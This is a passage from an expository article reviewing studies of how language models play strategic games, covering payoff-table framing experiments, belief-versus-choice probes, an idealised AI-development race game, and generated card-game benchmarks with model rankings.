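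These earlier programs matter for how a tester scores an agent's play. Trade and negotiation are not zero-sum, so if an agent departs from the equilibrium of a small trading game, the tester can't assume that following the equilibrium would have worked better in a real market. Designers who add detail to a simulation also tend to give the agent more options than its rivals. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent may be able to run loyalty schemes and bulk discounts while its rival can only copy yesterday's price. The highest-scoring agent may then be using the plan that would fail soonest against a rival with the same tools.

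## Two-choice games and race games told in different words

A payoff table with four cells gives an agent very little to exploit, because it has no simulation errors such as weightless missiles or faulty contact physics. But a language model receives the table as text, usually with a story around it, and may respond to the story instead of the numbers. Researchers can test this by changing either the wording or the payoffs while keeping the other fixed.

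### Four games and five stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied both the game and the story used to present it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are long out of date, so the results are only of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

The four games differ only in how their four payoffs rank. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.

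| Game | Ranking of payoffs | What pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defecting, whatever the other player does |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Doing the opposite of the other player |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Doing the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's delight | R > T > S > P | Cooperating, whatever the other player does |

The two grocers from the first section play approximate versions of three of these games, depending on their shelf space. They face a prisoner's dilemma with room for 100 boxes, a stag hunt with room for 75, and something close to a prisoner's delight with room for 60.

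Lorè and Heydari combined each game with five stories: a summit between two heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, two industry leaders making a joint commitment on the environment, two teammates competing for a promotion, and two friends looking for a compromise. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model. They then used dominance analysis to separate the effect of the game from that of the story. They fitted a statistical model that predicts cooperation from both, removed each predictor in turn, and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

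For GPT-4, the game mattered more than the story. In four of the five stories, it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games. In the fifth, where the players are friends, it always cooperated. The game also mattered more for LLaMa-2, but by a smaller margin. For GPT-3.5, every story ranked above every game, but the highest score for any story or game was about 0.016, compared with 0.186 for GPT-4, so neither explained much of its behaviour. It mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where a player can only lose points by defecting.

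GPT-4 behaved as if it compared only R with T, which determines the best reply to a cooperator, and ignored the comparison of S with P, which determines the best reply to a defector. This shortcut gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma and the prisoner's delight, so GPT-4's choices can look strategic, but it makes snowdrift look like a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4's written reasoning often described the other games as prisoner's dilemmas. Dominance analysis can't detect the shortcut because it measures how much choices vary with the game, not whether they vary in the right direction, so a model that got every game backwards could score as high as one that played perfectly.

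### Stories without a payoff table

A model that sees the payoffs can tell that it is playing a game, and its training data includes a great deal about these games. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, therefore hid the payoff table. They gave the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to Llama 3.3, which wrote stories to fit them without stating any numbers. The stories differed in topic (from fifth-century politics to sport), in whether the world was real or imaginary, and in whether the two parties were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. Llama wrote 100 stories for each combination. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then chose between decisions A and B in each story twice, with the labels swapped the second time. They were told to consider only the situation described and ignore any future dealings.

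GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral parties 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. Whether the world was real or imaginary made almost no difference on average, but it made a large difference in some cases. In stories about fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated with allies 98% of the time when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary, and Robinson and Burden don't know why.

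One reason to be careful with these figures is that when the story changes, a model may treat the new story as a different game. In one sample story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible terms for loans. If both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If only the Fund chooses flexible terms, it gains a short-term advantage in influence. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the Fund prefers that advantage to the shared success, and the story doesn't specify this. For a reader who would prefer the shared success, the game is a stag hunt, in which it is sound to cooperate with a trusted ally.

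In their explanations, the models often recognised the game's structure. Even when a model said it faced a prisoner's dilemma, its choices varied across stories as much as when it didn't. Failure to recognise the game therefore can't fully explain the variation, although a model that recognises the dilemma may still care what happens to its partner.

### What a model infers and what it then does

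A player who chooses badly may have misjudged the opponent, or may have judged the opponent correctly and failed to act on that judgment. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured these two failures separately. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They also tested models on a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor, but the two-choice games give the clearest results.

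In these games the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent chose action A with a fixed probability that the model wasn't told. The researchers gave the model the payoffs and up to 30 past rounds, and it answered with a single letter. To find out what the model had inferred about the opponent, they asked it directly and also trained a probe, a simple linear formula that estimates the opponent's true probability from the activity inside the model just before it answers. They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief, which means that the information can be read from the model's activity, whether or not the model uses it.

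An estimate of the opponent turns into a choice by a short calculation. In one of the study's payoff tables, the model earns 3.7 for A against A, 9.1 for A against B, 8.5 for B against A and 4.2 for B against B. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A earns an average of

0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32,

and B earns

0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21.

The best response is B. It stays B as long as the opponent plays A more than about half the time, so even a rough estimate is usually good enough.

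The models made poor use of that estimate. Llama's choices closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. A best response to its internal belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Across the three models, best responses to their internal beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games, though this figure counts even tiny gains. Acting on their stated beliefs about the opponent would also have improved their play.

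The task did not require a sophisticated belief about the opponent. A linear formula using only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, because the answer is close to a tally of past moves. The models failed to use that tally to compare the two options and name the better one. Llama's choice also depended on which letter labelled the best response, though the label had no effect on the payoffs. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was called B. The preference stayed with the letter A even when the researchers listed B first.

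The models also got worse at inference when it took more steps. They were told that the opponent was one of two types and tested on whether they could work out which. When the types differed only in how often they played A, the larger models' internal beliefs were right more than 75% of the time. When the types behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, which meant keeping separate tallies, accuracy fell below 65%. The internal beliefs also got worse as games went on. By round 10, they followed Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, less than half as closely as at the start.

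Requiring a one-letter answer with no prior reasoning is a harsh test, and newer models that can reason first do much better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, mostly stopped favouring particular letters. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered immediately, favoured B. In games with two actions, a best response to its stated belief would have improved its expected payoff only 8.5% of the time. With three actions, that rose to 28.1%, so adding one option brought back part of the gap between its stated beliefs and its choices.

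Sobotka and colleagues then retold the two-choice games as decisions by a chief executive who regularly meets a counterpart from another firm, using prompts adapted from Lorè and Heydari. The payoffs and past moves stayed the same. The models' internal beliefs were still more accurate than their stated ones, still got less accurate when the inference took more steps, and still drifted in long games. The smaller models became worse at estimating the opponent's strategy, perhaps because they had more irrelevant text to process. They conclude that abstract wording explains neither of the gaps they found. That conclusion is too strong for the gap between belief and action, because the results they report for the chief executive story are about beliefs, not choices. A story could change a model's choices without changing its estimate of its opponent, as GPT-4's behaviour among friends suggests.

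### The right proportions from the wrong rule

Cooperation rates and similar averages can also hide how an agent chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random and one who always copies the opponent's last move may both play each move a third of the time against a varied opponent. But an opponent who notices the copying can win every round by playing the move that beats their own last one, such as paper after rock.

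Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used this game to test whether models can recognise and follow such rules. The models read between 100 and 1,000 rounds and matched each player to a strategy from a fixed list. In a second experiment, the models also had to continue the game for another 1,000 rounds as those players would.

All seven models tested were worse, on average, at recognising players who responded to past moves than players who chose rock, paper and scissors in set proportions. Longer records of play didn't help and often made the models less accurate, although a standard statistical method identified every player correctly at every length. A misidentified player could still look right when play continued, because 41.8% of the 282 strategies that the models got wrong produced almost exactly the right proportions of moves.

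A model could identify a player's rule correctly and still apply it wrongly. To keep early mistakes from compounding, Wang and colleagues also gave the models the true history at each step and asked only for the next move. DeepSeek's reasoning model was right 93.3% of the time, GPT-5 82.5% and GPT-5-mini 54.2%. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. When GPT-5-mini had correctly identified the player's rule, its accuracy rose, but only to 70%.

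A further experiment removed the opponent and the language of the game, and asked the model only to continue a sequence. Performance still fell as each item depended on more of the earlier ones, even when the prompt stated the rule, so a confusing story can't explain the drop. Imitating a player is a different task from playing well, but the warning also applies to studies of an agent's own play, because a cooperation rate of 60% could come from an agent that responds to each of its partner's moves or from one that ignores its partner and cooperates at random 60% of the time.

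### A race between AI companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to carry out checks of this kind before discussing strategy. Their game is an idealised race between companies developing AI, with only a few more rules than a payoff table.

In each round, two companies choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. If both choose safe development, each earns 1.0 for the round, and if both choose unsafe, each earns 2.0. If their choices differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or they share it if they are tied.

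The winner of a race can lose everything. The probability is the race's maximum risk, which is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90, multiplied by the share of rounds the winner played unsafely. A company that finishes behind doesn't face this risk and keeps its round-by-round earnings. For a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give the following expected payoffs.

| Company's plan | Rival's plan | Risk 0.10 | Risk 0.60 | Risk 0.90 |
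|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once | Always unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

The two "once" rows are surprising. Against a company that is always safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize at little risk, because a lead of half a step is enough. A rival that copies the last move draws level a round later, unless the race ends first. Against a company that is always unsafe, the best plan at the highest risk is to be unsafe in every round but one and lose narrowly, since only winners can suffer a setback. If the game is meant to represent accidents among real AI developers, the loser's immunity to setbacks is an artefact, and losing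 on purpose to benefit from it is an exploit, which is possible even in a game this small. The number of unsafe choices alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent understood the race.

Pham and colleagues compare their models with people and with a theoretical benchmark. The benchmark has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. It simulates a population in which successful strategies spread, and predicts unsafe play in 99.2% of choices at the lowest risk level, 98.0% at the middle level and 1.9% at the highest. Because it leaves out both "once" plans, it predicts which of these simple strategies survive, not the best way to play. At the middle level, the predicted outcome is bad for everyone, since two unsafe companies have an expected payoff of 27.2 each, compared with 59 each for two safe ones.

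The human data come from an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the new study. Their 341 participants did not follow the theory either. They showed no clear difference between the middle and highest risk, where the benchmark predicts that unsafe play will collapse. Their choices instead followed the rival's previous move.

Five of the models, each playing against copies of itself, made unsafe choices at these rates.

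| | Risk 0.10 | Risk 0.60 | Risk 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models acted more safely as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It made unsafe choices 33% of the time overall in the first five rounds, which implies that it was mostly safe at the middle level. These choices give a company the best payoff if its rival always does the same as it does, because two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones at the lowest risk (61.2 against 59) and much worse at the other levels. Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, so this may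 have been good reasoning, but a simple rule such as "take small risks and avoid large ones" would produce the same choices.

Averages are misleading here too. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each next choice from the state of the race and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of that reliance when predicting people's choices, but only 7% when predicting GPT-5.4-nano's, which no combination of facts predicted much better than chance.

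The same measure gave the rival's last move 43% of the weight for Opus 5. The paper explains that this came from the risk level, which determined what both copies did, and not from a human-like habit of answering in kind. Each copy's last move only indicated the risk level. Games between copies of one model are therefore a poor way to find out whether it responds to its opponent.

The paper's title refers to another comparison, in which Pham and colleagues grouped similar races into eleven common patterns. People's races fell into all eleven, while almost all of the two Claude models' races fell into just two of the patterns. The contrast is real but a little unfair, since it compares 340 different people with repeated runs of single models. One person who played the race 60 times might also show only a few patterns.

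The game also comes in versions for three to five companies. If D is the number of safe companies plus 1.5 times the number of unsafe ones, each safe company earns 4/D − 1 in a round and each unsafe one earns 6/D. For two companies, this gives the payoffs above. When every company is safe, each earns 1.0 a round with two companies, 0.33 with three, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. Adding a competitor therefore also changes the payoffs. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of choices with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano in 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. The researchers acknowledge that these figures can't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

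The effect of a company's position in the race is just as hard to interpret. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last (33.1%) than when it led (19.7%), which resembles people taking risks to catch up. When the prompt gave the company's executive a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 50.2% of the time when last and 63.2% when leading. This is probably because unsafe choices put a company in the lead, so the leaders include more companies that were already inclined to make them.

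### When an agent can't follow the game

The researchers run their checks in a fixed order, starting with whether the game engine applies the rules correctly. Only the engine calculates progress, payoffs and the final result, and they treat the whole race as contaminated if any answer doesn't fit the required format. Next they test whether the model can recall the rules and work out their consequences. They then reword the game to see whether the model's choices stay the same, and finally compare those choices with human ones.

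Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave these results on 685 answers about the race.

| What the model had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A researcher who asked only about the rules would have concluded that the model understood the game.

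Failures lower in the table matter because whether a choice is strategic depends on what the player thinks it will do. Suppose a company is half a step behind in round 6 and plays unsafe. If it knows that drawing level means half the prize and some chance of losing everything, it has taken a calculated gamble. But the record of the race would look the same if it thought that setbacks also hit losers, or had simply picked the higher payoff for the round. A researcher could normally separate these explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent responds. But if the maximum risk rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the agent carries on as before, it may be indifferent to risk or it may not know how risk enters the final score. The result supports neither explanation, because the game as the agent understands it may not have changed.

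This is a serious problem for the study, because the published check covers only Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven models compared with people. Many of those seven are far more capable and might well pass, but until someone tests them, their choices in the race show how they behaved but are poor evidence of strategy.

A failed check also doesn't prove that an agent has no strategy. During play, the prompt states the round and the public state of the race, so the model doesn't need to remember them. A model's answers may also leave out information it holds internally. Sobotka and colleagues found that internal beliefs were usually more accurate than stated ones. In their hardest condition, neither questions nor probes could reliably identify the opponent's type. Llama would have failed a quiz about types there, yet it still chose the best response to the opponent's type 94% of the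 time. The researchers suspect that it worked directly from the past moves and the payoffs without inferring a type.

Answering questions about the rules correctly isn't enough either, since GPT-5-mini had trouble with rules it had correctly identified. It's best to question the same model alongside play, with the same prompt, and to ask what a choice leads to as well as what the rules are.

### Whether responding to the story is a mistake

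Pham and colleagues' rewording test presented the race through eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Qwen's rate of unsafe play differed from its rate in a plain version by up to 34 percentage points. The stories made a difference only when P meant safe, but the researchers assigned the letters by run number, so they can't fully separate the effect of the letters from that of the run. Qwen also failed the comprehension questions for these versions, with 12.5% correct on updating the state. The test shows that the output was unstable, but it can't show that a story distorted the model's strategy, because nobody has shown that the model had one.

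Responding to the story isn't necessarily a mistake, even for a model that understands the game. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people, too, made different choices depending on whether a game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community one. A story gives a player evidence about who the other player is, what that player expects and what counts as decent conduct. An agent that ignored this evidence would reason worse, especially in a single round, when it has no other evidence to use.

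Whether such evidence can justify a different choice depends on the game. With room for 75 boxes, a grocer who thinks the rival will keep its price high with probability p expects 250p + 125(1 − p) from doing the same and 225p + 150(1 − p) from cutting. Keeping the price high is better when p is above one half. A sentence about the grocers' long friendship could reasonably raise p from 0.4 to 0.6, which would change the best response from cutting to keeping the price high. With room for 100 boxes, cutting pays more whatever the rival does, so no belief about the rival's price can justify keeping one's own high. To have a reason to keep it high, an agent would have to care about the rival's earnings, follow a norm against undercutting, or expect to meet the rival again.

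Pairing each of several stories with each of several games, as Lorè and Heydari did, therefore separates some errors from reasonable responses. If an agent wants only its own points, a story may change its choices in the stag hunt and snowdrift but should not change them in the prisoner's dilemma or the prisoner's delight. GPT-4 failed this test when it cooperated with friends in the prisoner's dilemma. It stressed the value of a lasting relationship in its explanations, although the description of the game excluded one. This is an error under the terms of the game, but it is a useful finding for someone who wants to know how a model would advise two actual friends, and it may be good advice.

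Changes that carry no information are the easiest to judge. Labelling an action "A" doesn't make it more profitable, so preferring it for its label is a defect under any theory of rational choice. Robinson and Burden swapped their labels so that such a preference would cancel out in the averages. However, their main comparisons can't show whether a model is making an error or responding to information, because the story is its only source of information about the payoffs. Their design is better suited to finding out how a model behaves in situations described the way people normally describe them.

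Measuring beliefs and choices together is more direct. The researcher asks, under each story, how likely the other player is to cooperate, and checks whether the model's choice is a best response to its answer. If the story changes the belief and the choice follows, the model has treated the story as evidence. If only the choice changes, the story has affected the model's goals or triggered some habit. The question should go to a separate copy of the model, because Sobotka and colleagues found that writing a belief into the prompt strongly affects the next action. Their probes would make the question unnecessary. Their version with the chief executive needed only a report of the choices to complete the test.

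Researchers can also give the agent better evidence than the story provides. After 30 rounds, an agent has learned far more from its rival's moves than from a sentence about friendship, so the story should affect its play less. Pham and colleagues could test this with their method of replaying recorded moments of the race with the same history but different stories. When they did so, Qwen's unsafe play still differed by up to 16.7 points. If a model had passed the comprehension questions, a gap that large late in a race would be hard to justify as a sensible use of information.

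Instructions about character belong in a separate category. Pham and colleagues gave the companies' executives six levels of appetite for risk, and moving from the lowest to the highest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 points, depending on the model. In people, risk appetite measured before the race had almost no relation to their choices. A model that plays recklessly because its prompt describes a reckless executive is following instructions, so a researcher shouldn't count that as instability.

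Giving people the same stories shows whether a model's response is humanlike, but not whether it is correct, since the stories may mislead people too. The better complement is to keep the words and change the game's structure. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance of another round, and Google's and OpenAI's models changed their behaviour in opposite directions. The AI race also varies the structure, with three risk levels. An agent that follows the payoffs should respond to such changes even when only one number in the prompt differs, and should ignore a swap of letters even when it changes every line.

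## Card games generated with new rules

A model may recognise a well-known game no matter how a researcher words it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The games are equivalent because the nine numbers fit in a three-by-three grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. GPT-5 nano named tic-tac-toe in 93% of the summaries of its reasoning. It still named the game in 42% when the researchers added 5 to every number and raised the target to 30.

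When a model recognises a game, a researcher can't rule out that it is recalling how to play, though recognition doesn't prove this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries for the version with larger numbers, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal. New rules guard against recall better than new words do, because nobody has published advice on a game that has just been created.

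*GameBench* (2024), an older collection of tests, used existing board and card games but excluded any with a published strategy guide or an online strategy forum. Obscure games are in limited supply, though, and they become less obscure once researchers use them to test models. A program that generates games can keep producing new ones.

### Games written by a language model

For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules of 1,000 two-player games and then program each one. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. Each number adds its value to the player's score, but a non-prime also gives the rival the sum of its factors.

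The researchers trained a program to play each game by having it play against itself, and used a weaker version of that program as the opponent for the model being tested. They discarded games that crashed, ran on too long or in which no version of the program could reliably beat another. The remaining 126 games make up the gg-bench benchmark. The models tested are now outdated. Those that answered without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of their games, and o1 and two other reasoning models won 31% to 36%.

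Filtering reduced combat games from 31% of the collection to 9% and raised number games from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are easier to program. The novelty of the games depends on the model that writes them. When GPT-4o wrote 1,000 games, only ten remained after filtering, and eight of those were almost identical to tic-tac-toe.

It is harder to check whether the code matches the rules that players read. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found that the code matched in all ten. But if a quarter of the games contained errors, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors about 6% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, object that pipelines of this kind check only that the code runs, not that it implements the intended game. In their system, which generates games for training models, a second model programs each game from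 the same description without seeing the first version. The system rejects the game if the two programs ever produce different outcomes.

### Games assembled from parts

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that assembles two-player card games from ready-made modules, such as dealing, betting, peeking at a card, swapping cards and holding an auction. Each module comes with its own rule text, so the generator produces the rulebook along with the game, and no model has to write the rules. The games are zero-sum, and each player has some hidden cards. The stored settings and a single seed number are enough to rebuild a game.

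Random assembly often produces bad games. The generator simulates 2,000 deals of each candidate with players who move at random, and rejects the game in any of these cases:

- Players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions in the rules almost always hold or almost never do.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
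- The rules contain a branch that can never happen.

Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. The researchers then picked 50 that differed as much as possible on some preliminary measures of complexity.

### One generated game

Game 4643 uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and of hearts. Two players, Alice and Bob, each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards. Alice secretly sees one of Bob's cards if hers are all of one suit. Bob sees at least one of Alice's cards if his are all of one suit or include two clubs. Alice therefore sees any of the other's cards in one in seven deals and Bob in four in seven, so a fair comparison requires each model to play both seats.

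In the first betting round, a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. Before the second round, each player may peek at one of the other player's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. Both players then draw a card, and whoever has more chips gets another peek. Bets in the second round are 1 chip.

If either player has a pair after the betting, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and their choices together determine who pays chips and who draws a card. If Alice has a king, each player may then swap a random card with the other. Finally, the players add up their cards, and the higher total wins the pot. Tens count 10, jacks 11 and queens 12. A king counts 13 but carries a penalty of 3, so it is worth the same as a ten. A pair of jacks earns 3 extra points.

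Some consequences of these rules are easy to miss. For example, the optional peek is worthless because it comes just before both players draw the last cards in the deck. Each player then holds four of the eight cards and can identify the other four by elimination. How often a model risks a chip on this peek would be a simple measure of how well it has understood the game.

Players who size the first bet only by the strength of their hand overlook that it can also change the rest of the game. Betting ends once a player has 3 chips or fewer, so if one player bets 4 or more and the other calls, there is no second round and two cards stay in the deck. If either player has a pair, which happens in three deals out of five, the choice of Press, Hold or Bluff determines whether Alice, Bob or neither draws one of those cards. Four cards are worth at least 40 points and three at most 37, so a player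 who draws is certain to win the pot.

### Measuring what makes a game hard

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated five measures of complexity for each game without using results from language models. They simulated play between simple programs, some moving at random and others following the better half of 200 randomly generated strategies.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players can face |
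| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes from one opponent to another |
| Information | How much a player loses by planning without regard to its own cards |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one, such as a slightly larger bet |

Temporal contingency matters most for the results. Suppose a player can bet or check, and two futures are equally likely. If betting earns 6 chips in the first future and 2 in the second, while checking earns 4 and 0, betting is better by 2 chips in both, so temporal contingency is 0. If checking earns 2 and 6 instead, the best action depends entirely on which future occurs, so temporal contingency is 1, its maximum.

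The name is a little misleading, because a high score can come from hidden cards as well as from later decisions. The researchers point out that a game in which a player guesses the result of a hidden coin toss also scores 1, although it involves no planning.

### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches across the 50 games. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and the other three in September. Each match was a single deal. The models received the rulebook, a description of what they could see and a list of legal actions, but no information about their opponent's identity or earlier deals. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats.

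The table gives each model's strength in chips per game relative to the average of the twelve models. The difference between two models' strengths is the expected margin between them, counting both the chips one gains and the chips the other loses.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
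| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The asterisks mark the September models, which played only three to five opponents each. The intervals of the top four overlap, so their order is uncertain.

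The performance gaps between models are wider in games with higher temporal contingency, where the best action depends more on how the rest of the deal unfolds. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.83 chips in the third of games with the lowest temporal contingency, 3.00 in the middle third and 4.96 in the highest third. The gap between the top six models and the weakest three also grew with the size of the state space, but it shrank as opponent dependence increased.

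Larger stakes explain some of the widening. The researchers combined the five measures into a single complexity score, and the spread between models on the eight highest-scoring games was 1.7 times the spread on all fifty. When they adjusted for how much each game's payoffs vary under random play, the ratio fell to 1.35. They had also fitted the score to the models' results, which biases the selection towards games with wide gaps, but choosing the eight games by temporal contingency alone gave almost as large a spread.

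The models also made only 2.2 to 2.8 decisions per match on average, so success in these games involves little long-range planning. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both near the top of the table, each lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a search program in Rada and Lisý's tests. They made 11 and 14 moves on average before losing, in a game where perfect play lasts at least 20 moves per player. Connect Four is far more familiar than any of the generated games, so familiarity did not guarantee good play.

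In an earlier version of their study, which used nine models and six complexity measures, Shadarevian and colleagues reported that two of the top three models were noticeably more erratic than the third across similar games. The latest version corrects for sampling noise and can't detect differences that small.

### How close the models come to perfect play

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against an equilibrium strategy in each. No player can beat such an opponent on average over both seats, so the best a model can do is break even. The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.28. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

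Breaking even shows that the frontier models made few outright mistakes, but not that they were playing an equilibrium themselves. Equilibrium players often randomise between actions to stay unpredictable, for example by bluffing a third of the time. Against such a player, every action in the opponent's equilibrium mix earns the opponent the same on average. A model that always bluffs in that situation therefore breaks even too, although a rival who noticed could exploit the habit.

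The models did have predictable habits. Researchers repeated the same prompt ten times in situations where equilibrium play is random, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of those situations. This is a small weakness in these games, since an opponent who knew how Astra played at those points could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal, compared with 0.13 against the weakest models.

The researchers also checked individual decisions from the tournament in 24 of the solved games. At every level of difficulty, at least 98.6% of Astra's decisions lost nothing against equilibrium play. For the frontier models combined, this share fell from 98% in the easiest third of the games to 93% in the hardest. But the researchers could check only two of the sixteen games in the hardest third, so the evidence of near-perfect play comes mostly from easier games. The models differ most in games where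 the best move is unknown.

The stronger models probably did not rank higher because they remembered poker strategy. If they had, their lead should have shrunk in games less like poker. Instead it grew, and after the researchers adjusted for the five complexity measures, a game's distance from two well-studied forms of poker made no difference to that lead.

### When reasoning about the opponent pays

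Against a weak opponent, a good player should score higher than an equilibrium player would, because it can exploit the opponent's mistakes. To test this skill, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete playing programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs on the same deals, with or without the program's full strategy in the prompt.

Seeing the strategy raised the models' results by 0.72 chips per game (interval 0.19 to 1.30). In five solved games, the researchers could also score each model's result from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best).

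| Model | Opponent's strategy shown | Opponent's strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values slightly above 1 are within sampling error. A frontier model that knows its opponent's plan can therefore come very close to a best response. Sobotka and colleagues' models often failed at this step when they had to answer without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 did no better when it was given the plan.

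In the ordinary tournament, the models had to guess how their opponent would play, which mattered a lot in one three-card game. Its rules reveal who holds the queen, so the other player must have the jack or the king. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium, in which that player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times out of thirteen. The player with the queen then does equally well by calling or folding. In practice, the player who bet almost always had the king, so folding the queen was right, and GPT-5.4 did so. Astra's bluffs would have been correct against an equilibrium opponent, but Llama called every time, and Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra's strength in this game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall.

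To see which kinds of reasoning were associated with success, the researchers had a model grade 9,778 written explanations of moves on a scale from 0 to 3. Each extra point for reasoning about a player's own cards was worth 1.15 chips more in games with a high information score than in other games. Each extra point for planning ahead was worth 0.93 chips more in games with high temporal contingency. They found no such benefit from reasoning about the opponent.

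These are only correlations. For example, an explanation may discuss the player's cards at length because the cards are decisive. Neither link was statistically significant when the researchers used the six measures from the earlier version of the study. Their experiment with longer thinking is better evidence of cause, because it compared high-effort and low-effort versions of the same model on the same deals against the same opponents. More effort brought gains in all four model families, from 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, but only the largest gain was significant, and it came from just three games.

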